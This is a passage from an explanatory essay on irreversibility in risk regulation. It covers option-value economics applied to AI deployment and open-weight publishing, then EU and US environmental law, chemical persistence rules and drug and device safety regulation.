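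Option value can therefore favour either acting early or waiting. Judge Richard Posner has argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gases have option value because they make it cheaper to stop warming later. Sunstein agrees that this matters, but replies that Posner should also count the sunk cost of the cuts. He quotes Fisher, who thought it unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty meant that governments should control emissions sooner or later.

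The best reply to this objection is to compare how much each choice rules out. In the worked example, waiting is attractive because the company can still deploy in period two. If refusing were also permanent, perhaps because the engineers would leave and nobody could rebuild the system, it would be worth 0, less than the 2 from irreversible deployment. A temporary pause and a permanent ban therefore need different justifications, even when they respond to the same danger.

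A related objection is that waiting can permanently lose some benefits. Sunstein points out that if officials delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will have the oil when it would otherwise have been available. The worked example includes this kind of loss, but it is small. Suppose instead that the AI system would help doctors during an epidemic, so that a safe system yielded 18 in period one and 10 in period two. Irreversible deployment would then be worth (0.7 × 18 − 6) + 1, or 7.6, which is more than the 7 from waiting. A large enough immediate benefit can therefore outweigh option value.

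The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein cites, argued that it makes little sense for people today to pay for the problems of future generations, who will almost certainly be richer. They will probably also know more. But neither wealth nor knowledge will help them save something that is already gone. Schelling's argument is therefore strongest for damage that richer people could repair, which is another reason to assess reversibility separately.

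Sunstein adds two qualifications. Keeping options open may burden mainly poor people, for example if strict emissions limits slow a poor country's growth. And flexibility is not always desirable. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would lead him to choose badly. A legislature that expects industry to lobby for weaker rules might likewise prefer a fixed limit to one that officials can revise. Some precaution clauses in environmental treaties could serve this purpose.

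The balance between these considerations depends on the speed of learning relative to the speed of the harm. On climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. It reports that studies with realistic figures usually favour early action, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

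### Whether expecting to learn always favours caution

Arrow and Fisher's officials face an all-or-nothing choice. Later theorists found that when decision-makers can choose how much to do, the prospect of learning does not always make them more cautious. Larry Epstein analyzed the general problem in 1980, and Charles Kolstad and Alistair and David Ulph studied it for pollution and global warming in the 1990s. A government that expects to learn more about the harm from emissions may emit more now because it can plan to cut harder if the harm proves severe. This works only if later cuts could still prevent most of the damage.

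In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) describe one of Epstein's examples. A woman divides her wealth between spending and saving over three periods. After the first, she will learn something about the return on her later savings. The prospect of learning may make her save less, even though money she spends is gone and saving would keep her options open. Because she will make better choices once she has the information, she can expect to be better off later. If she strongly prefers an even standard of living, she will spend some of that gain now.

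Narain and colleagues defend the original argument by showing that some conditions other economists had called necessary are only sufficient, so the argument can hold without them. They accept that Epstein's saver is a real exception but consider her a special case. She cares more about having enough in each period than about the total, whereas analysts of an investment normally add up its benefits over time, discounting later ones. In Narain and colleagues' simulations, the exception arose from this reluctance to trade one period against another, not from risk aversion.

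Fisher helped create the argument that he and his co-authors defend, but their distinction is useful. A decision whether to release a particular AI system is often close to all-or-nothing, and analysts would normally add up its costs and benefits, so the original argument fits it well. For decisions about amounts, such as how much computing power a company may use next year, analysts need a fuller model to tell whether the prospect of learning favours a lower limit.

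### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have applied these ideas to AI and reached different conclusions about how fast society should adopt it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, in which case some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. One of their examples is that schools may be unable to stop students from using language models even after it is clear that this harms learning.

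In this model people learn simply by watching. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology. When the potential damage is large, a sector should switch only if

G > μ × λ × η × L

Here G is the immediate gain from switching, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the present value of the total loss in that case. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and any immediate gain would justify adoption.

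Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. A 20-year average wait implies a rate of 5% a year, so the immediate gain must exceed 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of the potential loss. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In their example, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, adoption on the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

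If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. Their most surprising result is that when the possible damage is large, a more promising technology should be adopted more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so faster improvement makes the potential loss grow faster. A delay also gives up a smaller share of the benefits, because most of them lie far in the future.

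The result is sensitive to the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. In a sector where damage would be three times output, the potential loss L at the start is about 193 times the sector's annual output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, but 1,050 times if it improves by 3.8%. Most of the difference arises because 3.8% growth nearly offsets the 4% discount rate, so the discounted losses hardly shrink over time. The 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations of how the model works, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions. They also find that when damage is small relative to the technology's output, faster improvement raises the best rate of adoption.

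Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his main model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. If half of the potential users have the system, there is a 50% chance of noticing that it is harmful. He then asks whether the prospect of learning should speed up or slow down adoption in the first period:

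| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Speed up | Slow down if optimistic, speed up if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slow down if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

"Optimistic" means that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm before anyone learns anything. A pessimist would otherwise not adopt AI at all, so "speed up" may mean only a small trial.

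The worked example fits Gans's optimistic case, since one period of deployment is worth 1. Suppose the company can release the system to a share x of users in period one and can never withdraw it from them. If nobody notices harm, it releases the system to everyone in period two. The expected total is

1 + 7x − 6x²

Waiting (x = 0) gives 1 and full release (x = 1) gives 2, as before. But the best choice is to release the system to about 58% of users, which gives about 3. Those users then test the system for everyone else, and if the system proves harmful, the company has exposed fewer people.

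Which economic model is better depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman say that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for dangerous knowledge, since before the public can use an AI model, experts can test whether it gives useful instructions for making a poison. Gans's account is more convincing for harms that depend on how people behave. He points out that a new social media algorithm may look innocuous at first but affect behaviour more broadly once people use it. A regulator who applied one of these economic models to all AI risks would be too slow with some systems or too permissive with others.

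Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand its use of a technology but never reduce it, and some side effects may appear only after both wide use and enough time. They show that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This holds even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. They leave open how high the cap should be and who should set it.

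### Publishing a model's weights

When a company hosts an AI model on its own computers, it can change the model, block a user or shut the whole service down. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model where the company cannot see. Hosting therefore resembles the reversible deployment in the worked example, and publishing resembles the irreversible one. For the same model, the option-value argument supports a stricter limit on risk for publishing than for hosting.

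The argument also supports hosting a model before publishing its weights. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar sequence for AI releases in general. A regulator would either allow a release at once or first require a test with a limited number of users, then decide from the results whether to allow wider release or withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example. They mostly assume that developers can reverse a release. Developers cannot reverse the publication of weights, but they can run a hosted trial first and then decide whether to publish.

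A trial can be worthwhile even if hosting is less useful than publishing. Suppose that a safe model yields 8 per period when hosted and 10 when published, that an unsafe one still loses 20, and that people can learn which it is only by using the model. Hosting it in period one is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20, or −0.4. Publishing it in period two only if it is safe adds 0.7 × 10, or 7, for a total of 6.6, compared with 2 for publishing immediately.

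This calculation assumes that the hosted trial reveals the dangers of the published model. The trial may miss some, because users can't freely retrain a hosted model. The developer can look for these dangers by asking its own experts to remove the safeguards and test what the altered model can do, though they may not find them all. Giving the weights to 58% of users, as the calculation based on Gans's model might suggest, would not be a safe way to find the rest, because any of those users could share a copy and the weights could quickly reach everyone else.

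One reply that supporters of open weights can make is that permanence is part of the benefit. A hospital that builds its software on published weights knows that the developer cannot later raise the price or withdraw the model. Sunstein's point about Ulysses applies here, because users may value a developer's inability to change its mind. But the hospital would get the same protection if the weights were published a year later, after a trial, so this is a stronger objection to withholding the weights forever than to delaying their release.

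Another reply is that the harm may be temporary even though the weights are permanent. If a model helps criminals break into computers, software companies can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose these repairs cut the loss from an unsafe model from 20 in period one to 5 in period two. If people can learn whether the model is safe by waiting, publishing now is worth 1 + (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5), or 6.5, and waiting is worth 7, so the case for delay is weak. It is much stronger for a model that could help someone start a deadly epidemic, because later defences would not reverse the deaths.

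A developer may also argue that a rival is about to publish a similar model. If the rival will publish in period two whatever anyone learns, and its model has the same effects, the first developer's restraint prevents harm only in period one. Waiting is then worth 1 and publishing is worth 2. This reasoning is sound if the rival's release is certain, but two developers who each cite the other's plans may both publish models that neither would have published alone. A regulator who could restrain both would restore the value of waiting.

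The value of waiting also falls as developers learn more about a model. If two years of hosting and testing have left only a few doubts, and further tests are unlikely to settle them, the developer gains little by keeping the weights private for a third year. In the worked example, the limit for irreversible deployment would rise from 20% back to 33% once the developer had nothing left to learn by waiting.

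## Environmental law

Lawmakers have written duration and reversibility into environmental rules since 1970, when a new US statute required federal agencies to report the irreversible commitments their projects would involve. Some later rules also only require officials to consider duration and reversibility. Others attach consequences to them, such as a longer prison sentence for a polluter or a deadline for phasing out a chemical.

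### Screening projects in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), or Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, requires authorities to assess a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects before they approve it. Some projects always need an assessment. *EIA rulings*, a digest of EU court decisions, gives the example of sewage works that can serve the equivalent of more than 150,000 people. For many smaller projects, each country first decides whether an assessment is necessary, a step called screening, either case by case or by setting its own thresholds.

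Annex III of the directive lists the criteria that authorities must take into account when they screen a project. They cover the project itself, its location and its likely impact. For the impact, the criteria are:

- its magnitude and the area and population affected
- its nature
- whether it crosses a border
- its intensity and complexity
- its probability
- its expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility
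- how it adds to the impact of other projects
- whether the developer could effectively reduce it

Magnitude and intensity correspond roughly to severity, and the time until onset is latency. An authority that considered only probability and severity would therefore have ignored part of the list. Duration and reversibility were already on the list when EU lawmakers added onset in 2014.

The developer first describes the project and its likely significant effects. The authority then normally has up to 90 days to decide whether to require an assessment. Either way, it must publish its main reasons, with reference to the relevant criteria in Annex III. The annex contains no scores, weights or minimum figures. An authority may conclude that the permanent loss of two hectares of meadow is insignificant, as long as it has considered the permanence and can defend its reasons.

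Screening also decides only whether an assessment takes place. After a full assessment, the authority must incorporate its conclusions about the project's effects into its decision, but it may still approve a project that will do irreversible damage.

### "Serious or irreversible damage"

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is the best-known statement of the precautionary approach. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Irreversibility therefore helps determine whether the principle applies, since a threat must be serious or irreversible to qualify.

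Principle 15 applies to threats of "serious or irreversible" damage, so a serious but reversible oil spill meets the condition. Read literally, so does a trivial but permanent loss, such as the wisdom tooth in Sunstein's example. The principle doesn't specify how likely the damage must be or how much a government should spend to prevent it. It only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, so those questions have to be settled by the economic case for precaution.

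An Australian case illustrates the entry condition. In 2006 the telephone company Telstra appealed to the New South Wales Land and Environment Court after a Sydney council refused permission for a mobile phone base station, which residents feared would harm their health. State law contained a close copy of Principle 15. Judge Brian Preston held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. If both conditions hold, the developer has to show that the threat is absent or negligible. The station's expected emissions were far below the national safety limit, so Preston found no such threat, and Telstra won.

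The entry condition affected the outcome, because without it the residents' uncertainty might have been enough to shift the burden of proof. But the deciding question was whether there was any real threat at all, so the case is little guide to how a court would treat a small irreversible harm.

### The US duty to report irreversible commitments

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Title 42* of the US Code lists the statement's subjects, which include "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve.

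The US Forest Service has traditionally given "irreversible" and "irretrievable" different meanings. Mining ore is irreversible because the ore is gone. "Irretrievable" covers losses that end but cannot be made up. If a ski resort occupies a forest for thirty years, the timber that would have grown there in that time is irretrievable, but the decision is reversible because trees can grow again once the resort closes.

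Until 2023 the clause covered commitments of "resources" in general. Congress then inserted the word "Federal", which appears to exclude resources that belong to states or private owners, such as the groundwater under a farm. Even the older wording missed some lasting harm. An agency commits a resource by using it up or giving it away, so it could poison a river for a century without committing any resource in the ordinary sense. The statement must cover such damage under its other headings, where the law does not mention reversibility.

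NEPA does not require agencies to avoid the environmental harms they report. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the statute "does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes". Under NEPA, an agency may build a dam even after reporting that it will permanently flood a canyon.

Courts have nevertheless used irreversibility to decide when an agency must prepare its environmental impact statement. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. Some leases let the government forbid all activity on the surface, and the court held that it could sell these before preparing a statement. The government had to prepare the statement before selling leases without that power, because afterwards it could no longer prevent drilling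 altogether. The court's reasoning is close to the economists' argument for keeping a choice open.

The duty has become harder to enforce since 2025. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued rules on how agencies should carry out NEPA. After President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rules, the council concluded that without that order it lacked the authority to bind other agencies. It withdrew the rules in an interim rule in February 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. Each agency now relies on its own procedures. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations and moved its policies to a handbook, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). These changes did not remove the clause on irreversible commitments, which is part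 of the statute.

The Supreme Court has also told judges to intervene less. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that the agency reviewing a planned railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin did not have to assess the additional drilling and refining the line might encourage. The Council on Environmental Quality stresses that the ruling also requires lower courts to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions. An agency that plays down a permanent loss is now less likely to have to redo its environmental impact statement.

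Challengers may also soon have less time to sue. Congress passed a permitting bill for energy and infrastructure projects on December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, describes shorter timelines for NEPA reviews and critics' concern about narrower access to the courts. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries warned that the bill would cut the time for challenging a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).

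### Irreversible damage as a more serious crime

Duration and reversibility have stronger consequences in EU criminal law. *Directive (EU) 2024/1203 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Environmental Crime Directive, sets minimum rules that member states had to put into national law by May 21, 2026. It uses both at three stages of a case.

| Question for the court | Role of duration | Role of reversibility |
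|---|---|---|
| Is the damage "substantial"? | One of four factors | One of four factors |
| Is this the more serious offence? | Long-lasting damage can qualify | Irreversible damage can qualify |
| What can the offender be made to do? | Can affect the fine | Restore if reversible, compensate if not |

For many offences, such as illegally discharging solvent into a river, the prosecution has to show that the damage is, or is likely to be, substantial. The directive requires courts to consider "one or more" of four factors where relevant: the duration of the damage, its reversibility, its extent, and the earlier condition of the environment. A court could therefore find the damage substantial from its extent alone. Like the screening list, this test assigns no weights to the factors.

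The offence becomes a more serious "qualified" offence if the damage to the river's water is widespread, substantial and "either irreversible or long-lasting". Similar conditions apply to damage to large or valuable ecosystems, and destroying such an ecosystem also qualifies. The maximum prison sentence must be at least eight years for a qualified offence and at least five for the ordinary discharge offence. Pereira (2024) describes the qualified offences as comparable to ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, and attributes their inclusion largely to the European Parliament.

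At this second stage, the damage must be either long-lasting or irreversible. If a court is satisfied that damage to a river will last a long time, it does not have to decide whether the river can ever recover. This makes prosecution easier, because nobody can prove what future restoration might achieve. But the directive defines neither "long-lasting" nor "irreversible", so judges in one country might require five years of damage and judges in another thirty.

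The distinction matters again when the court decides on a remedy. Member states may provide, among other measures, for an order to restore the environment within a given period if the damage is reversible, or to pay compensation if it is irreversible or the offender is unable to restore it. A company that is able to clean up therefore cannot choose to pay instead. Voluntary restoration can also count as a mitigating circumstance.

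The directive partly guards against counting permanence twice. Irreversible or long-lasting damage to an ecosystem can be an aggravating circumstance that increases the sentence for an ordinary offence, but not for a qualified one, where the same damage has already raised the maximum. However, the directive does not prevent a judge from finding damage substantial mainly because it is irreversible, and then treating the same irreversibility as grounds for the qualified offence. The requirement that the damage also be widespread limits this problem, since a small permanent loss would not be enough.

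It is too early to tell whether the higher sentences deter anyone. The Commission has until May 2028 to report on whether member states have complied, and until May 2031 to evaluate the directive's effects.

### How long a chemical may last

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, has numerical limits for a substance's half-life, the time it takes for half of it to break down. A substance is "persistent" if its half-life exceeds the limit in any one of the environments below, which come from REACH Online's *Persistence*. REACH Online's entry on "very persistent" gives the stricter definition of that term.

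| Environment | Persistent: half-life above | Very persistent: half-life above |
|---|---|---|
| Sea water | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fresh or estuarine water | 40 days | 60 days |
| Marine sediment | 180 days | 180 days |
| Fresh or estuarine sediment | 120 days | 180 days |
| Soil | 120 days | 180 days |

If breakdown is steady, the share of a substance left after t days is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the half-life in days. After a year, about 12% is left if the half-life in soil is 120 days, and about 25% if it is 180 days.

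Persistence matters most when people keep releasing the substance. If a factory releases one kilogram of a chemical a day into a lake, and the chemical disappears only by breaking down, the amount in the water eventually levels off. In kilograms, that amount is the half-life in days divided by 0.693, or about 14 for a half-life of 10 days and 58 for 40 days. A chemical with a half-life of 20 years would build up to more than ten tonnes. After a ban, that amount would take between six and seven half-lives, or more than 130 years, to fall by 99%.

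A half-life measures how long a substance lasts, which may differ from how long its harm lasts. Quartz sand lasts almost indefinitely without poisoning people, and a short-lived chemical can cause permanent injury. REACH therefore combines persistence with other properties, as in its category for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative (they build up in living things) and toxic. A substance meets the bioaccumulation criterion if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 2,000 times that in the surrounding water.

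Another category covers substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative, meaning that their concentration in aquatic organisms is more than 5,000 times that in the water. These substances do not have to be toxic to qualify, because toxicity tests can miss effects that appear only after decades of exposure. By then the chemical may be in fish, people and breast milk all over the world, where nobody can collect it. REACH has no separate criterion for reversibility, but persistence and bioaccumulation together serve as a substitute for one.

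Rauert and colleagues (2014), in *Proposal for a harmonised PBT identification across different regulatory frameworks*, explain that once a substance is on REACH's authorisation list, its use in the EU must stop by a set date unless the Commission authorises it. The rules are stricter for biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poisons. Authorities generally refuse biocides containing a substance that is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). A substance that meets only two of the three PBT criteria becomes a candidate for replacement.

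The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, has set out criteria for substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic. A mobile substance binds only weakly to soil, so it can reach groundwater and then drinking water, even if it does not build up in animals. The agency also specifies a temperature for each half-life, such as 12°C in soil. Chemicals tend to break down more slowly in the cold, so a substance whose half-life is within the limit in a warm laboratory could exceed it in a German field.

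REACH's limits are easier to apply consistently than the screening list. According to REACH Online's *Annex XIII*, however, assessors must still use expert judgement to weigh all the relevant evidence, which may include several studies with different half-lives. The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent pollutants, uses a limit of six months for soil, so a substance with a soil half-life of 150 days is above the EU limit but below the treaty's. REACH's limits also don't distinguish among the most durable substances, so a substance with a soil half-life of 200 days is classed as "very persistent" along with one that has a half-life of 200 years.

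### Whether a list without weights changes decisions

Critics can argue that lists like Annex III leave the result to the official in charge. Suppose a town is screening two projects. One would drain four hectares of ancient peat bog for a car park, and the other would expose 3,000 residents to loud construction noise for eighteen months. An official who gives most weight to the number of people affected might ask for an assessment of the noisy project only. A colleague who gives most weight to reversibility might ask for one only for the car park, since the bog took thousands of years to form. Both could cite Annex III to justify their decisions.

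It is hard to know how often reversibility is decisive in such a decision, because authorities consider many factors together and need not rank them in their published reasons. Court rulings provide some evidence. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), decided under an earlier version of the directive, the EU's Court of Justice examined Irish rules that exempted projects below a certain size, including peat extraction on less than 50 hectares. The court held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering size alone, because a project of any size is likely to have significant effects if its nature creates a risk of substantial or irreversible change. Irreversibility was therefore part of the court's case against a threshold based only on size, but the court did not specify how much weight authorities should give reversibility when they do consider it.

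Supporters of discretion reply that no fixed set of weights would suit every place. The preamble to the European Union directive on impact assessment describes member states as best placed to apply the criteria in specific cases. Draining four hectares of bog is a greater loss in a county that has only five left than in one that has thousands. A rule that always put reversibility first would also require an assessment for minor works, because almost any new building permanently changes the soil beneath it.

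The duty to give reasons strengthens this reply. The Commission had identified screening as a weakness before the 2014 reform, and lawmakers responded by specifying how authorities must justify their decisions. Residents can now see whether an official considered the permanence of a loss, and can challenge a decision that ignored it. This is a good answer to the objection that officials can do as they like. It is a weaker answer to the objection that similar cases may be decided differently, because two officials who both mention reversibility can still give it very different weight. A rule could leave most of the weighing to officials and still require an assessment whenever a loss is both irreversible and more than minor.

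Screening may soon decide more cases. The European Commission (2025) has proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments without amending the existing directives. Chambers' *Commission proposal for a regulation to speed up environmental assessments* notes that the criteria for requiring an assessment would stay the same under the regulation's coordinated procedure. But the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)* describes a new test for changes to existing projects, such as converting a pipeline to another use. These changes would be screened first, and would need a full assessment only if they involved major works with risks similar to or greater than those of the original project.

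The environmental law group ClientEarth, in *Reckless Risk-taking*, expects some of the proposed measures to cause avoidable and irreversible harm. Member states agreed their negotiating position in September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reported. Parliament adopted its own in November, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, and the two still have to agree on a final text. If officials compare only the overall size of a change's risks with that of the original project's, an extension that permanently destroys a small wetland could avoid a full assessment because the original project put a larger area at risk of temporary damage.

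## Drug and medical device safety

Drug regulators can learn about permanent harm from experience because thousands or millions of people take the same medicine. Clinical trials alone miss much of this harm. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators and companies therefore keep monitoring medicines for harm after approval, a practice known as pharmacovigilance. The main regulators include the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also oversees medical devices.

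### Serious and severe harm

In pharmacovigilance, "severe" and "serious" have different meanings. "Severe" describes the intensity of a reaction, or how bad the harm is at its worst, while "serious" depends mainly on the outcome. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the US edition of an international guideline, gives a severe headache as an example of an event that may have little medical significance. Numbness in two fingers might never be intense, but it could be serious if it is permanent.

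The current definition for approved medicines comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It has applied in the EU since March 2026 under EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and the United States adopted the guideline the same month in FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). A reaction is serious if it:

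- results in death
- puts the patient at risk of death when it happens
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
- results in "persistent or significant disability/incapacity"
- is a birth defect
- is another important medical event that might endanger the patient, or might need treatment to prevent one of the outcomes above

The list addresses duration by including disability that is "persistent or significant". A fairly small disability can therefore qualify if it lasts, and a brief one can qualify if it is major. The guideline does not specify how many months count as persistent. It also doesn't require the harm to be irreversible, since a patient who spends one night in hospital and recovers fully has had a serious reaction. Seriousness is a yes-or-no test, unlike a disability-adjusted life year, and a reaction must pass it to qualify for fast reporting.

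Reporting deadlines in clinical trials are shorter for life-threatening harm than for permanent harm that doesn't endanger life. A company has seven days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. It would therefore have seven days to report an allergic reaction that nearly kills a patient who recovers within a day, but 15 days to report permanent blindness. The FDA explains that deaths and life-threatening reactions may lead regulators to consider suspending a trial, but a suspension would also protect other participants from going blind. California's AI law similarly reserves its shortest reporting deadline for imminent danger of death or serious injury.

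### Which warning signs regulators investigate first

A safety signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a new harm, or that a known harm has changed, for example by lasting longer than doctors thought. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes how European regulators handle signals. They first check whether the evidence justifies further analysis. A committee of safety experts then decides how urgently to assess the signal and whether to recommend action, such as a new warning or a restriction on use.

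To set priorities, regulators consider the severity, seriousness, outcome and reversibility of a reaction, and whether doctors could prevent it. They also consider how many patients take the medicine, how often the reaction occurs, what would happen to patients who stopped treatment, and whether they have alternatives. Like the EU's rules for screening building projects, the guideline does not assign weights to its factors. Suppose one medicine has 40 reports of a rash that clears within a week, and another has six reports of permanent hearing loss. An assessor could put the hearing loss first because it is irreversible, but the guideline does not require this.

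Reversibility therefore affects how soon regulators act, but it does not set a limit on how much harm they accept. The criteria may also change, since EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled an update of the module for the second quarter of 2026, following changes to companies' monitoring duties.

One common test of whether a medicine caused a reaction works poorly for permanent harm. In a "dechallenge", a doctor stops the medicine and watches whether the reaction fades. If it does, that is evidence that the medicine caused it. But a patient whose sight is permanently damaged will not recover after stopping the medicine, even if the medicine caused the damage. The harms that most need early action can therefore lack this evidence. Assessors have to rely more on other signs, such as a consistent delay between treatment and injury, or more injuries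 at higher doses.

Regulators can partly compensate for weak statistics. EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of medical conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Staff give special attention to reports of these conditions regardless of the statistical criteria they otherwise use to set priorities, so a few reports can be enough to start a review.

### Recall classes

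When a company recalls a product in the United States, the FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes. The table follows the definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Class | Harm the product could do |
|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Possible temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
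| III | Harm not likely |

Class II can include both a product that may well make people ill for a week and one that has a remote chance of killing them. In effect, the regulation allows reversibility to offset a higher probability, which is the basic idea of an irreversibility-weighted threshold. Assessors have to judge how much higher the probability can be, because the regulation gives no figures for "reasonable" or "remote".

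A recall's class affects how closely FDA supervises it. According to FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), staff usually check whether shops and hospitals have received the recall notice in Class I and II cases, preferably in person for Class I, but do not normally check in Class III cases. Local staff can close a Class II recall themselves but need the agency's specialist centre to agree before closing a Class I recall.

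FDA forms differ on how to classify permanent but non-fatal injuries. In a worksheet in the 2021 manual, the description of Class II defines "serious" harm as death or a threat to life. FDA's *Health Hazard Evaluation Form* (2007), from the agency's device centre, also counts permanent impairment as serious. The older definition makes more sense, because if only threats to life were serious, a product with a reasonable probability of blinding people would fit no class. The injury would be too mild for Class I, too permanent for Class II and too likely for Class III.

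The worksheet in the 2021 manual also ranks hazards from most to least severe: life-threatening harm, permanent impairment, harm that needs treatment to prevent or reverse permanent damage, and harm that is temporary or reverses without treatment. Reversibility is part of this severity scale, but readers can still tell from the ticked box whether the harm is permanent, which they could not tell from a numerical score. Assessors estimate the probability separately.

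Fixing a product does not necessarily reverse the harm it has done. In 2022 FDA proposed an order against Philips Respironics, whose recalled breathing machines contained foam that could break down into particles. FDA cited irreversible damage to lung tissue as one possible harm. The law behind the proposed order lets FDA require a company to repair, replace or refund a device, but none of these remedies would restore a patient's damaged lungs.

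### Weighing a device's benefits and risks

The FDA lists duration of harm as a separate factor when deciding whether to approve certain medical devices. Its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) contrasts devices that cause temporary, minor harm with those that cause repeated but reversible harm and those that cause permanent, debilitating injury. Reviewers consider duration together with severity. They also consider how long the benefit lasts, which matters because an implant might relieve pain for only two years but cause permanent nerve damage.

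The guidance includes a hypothetical implant for people with a severe chronic illness who have tried every other treatment. The figures for 1,000 patients would be roughly:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Substantial benefit | 750 |
| Death from the surgery | 10 |
| Harmful events after implantation | Fewer than 30 |

The implant typically stays in the body for life and may be difficult to remove. Even if doctors switch it off, it can break or provoke a reaction. The trial followed patients for only one year, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. FDA would probably still approve the device, because the illness is severe, there are few if any alternatives, and most patients are willing to take the risk. FDA could reduce the danger by limiting the device to specially trained surgeons.

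### Three drugs that can do permanent harm

Fluoroquinolones are antibiotics that millions of people take each year. In rare cases they damage tendons, nerves or muscles, and some patients remain disabled for years. In 2008 the FDA added its strongest type of warning about tendon damage, and in 2013 it warned that nerve damage could be permanent. Its staff later found 178 reports, submitted between 1997 and 2015, of previously healthy people who took the drugs for minor infections and had disabling problems in at least two body systems that lasted 30 days or more.

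These reports are hard to turn into a rate because doctors and patients report only some reactions and the agency's definition was narrow. But about 23 million Americans received fluoroquinolones from retail pharmacies in 2011. Even if the true number of cases were a hundred times higher than the number reported, there would be about 1,000 a year, or one for every 23,000 patients.

In 2016 the FDA advised doctors not to use fluoroquinolones for sinusitis, bronchitis and simple urinary infections if the patient had other options. It kept the drugs available for dangerous infections such as anthrax and plague. European regulators imposed similar restrictions in 2019. The risk of permanent harm from a course of treatment could be the same for a patient with sinusitis as for one with plague, but many cases of sinusitis clear up without antibiotics, while untreated plague is often fatal. The regulators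 therefore weighed the risk of disability against the benefit of each use, rather than setting a single acceptable probability.

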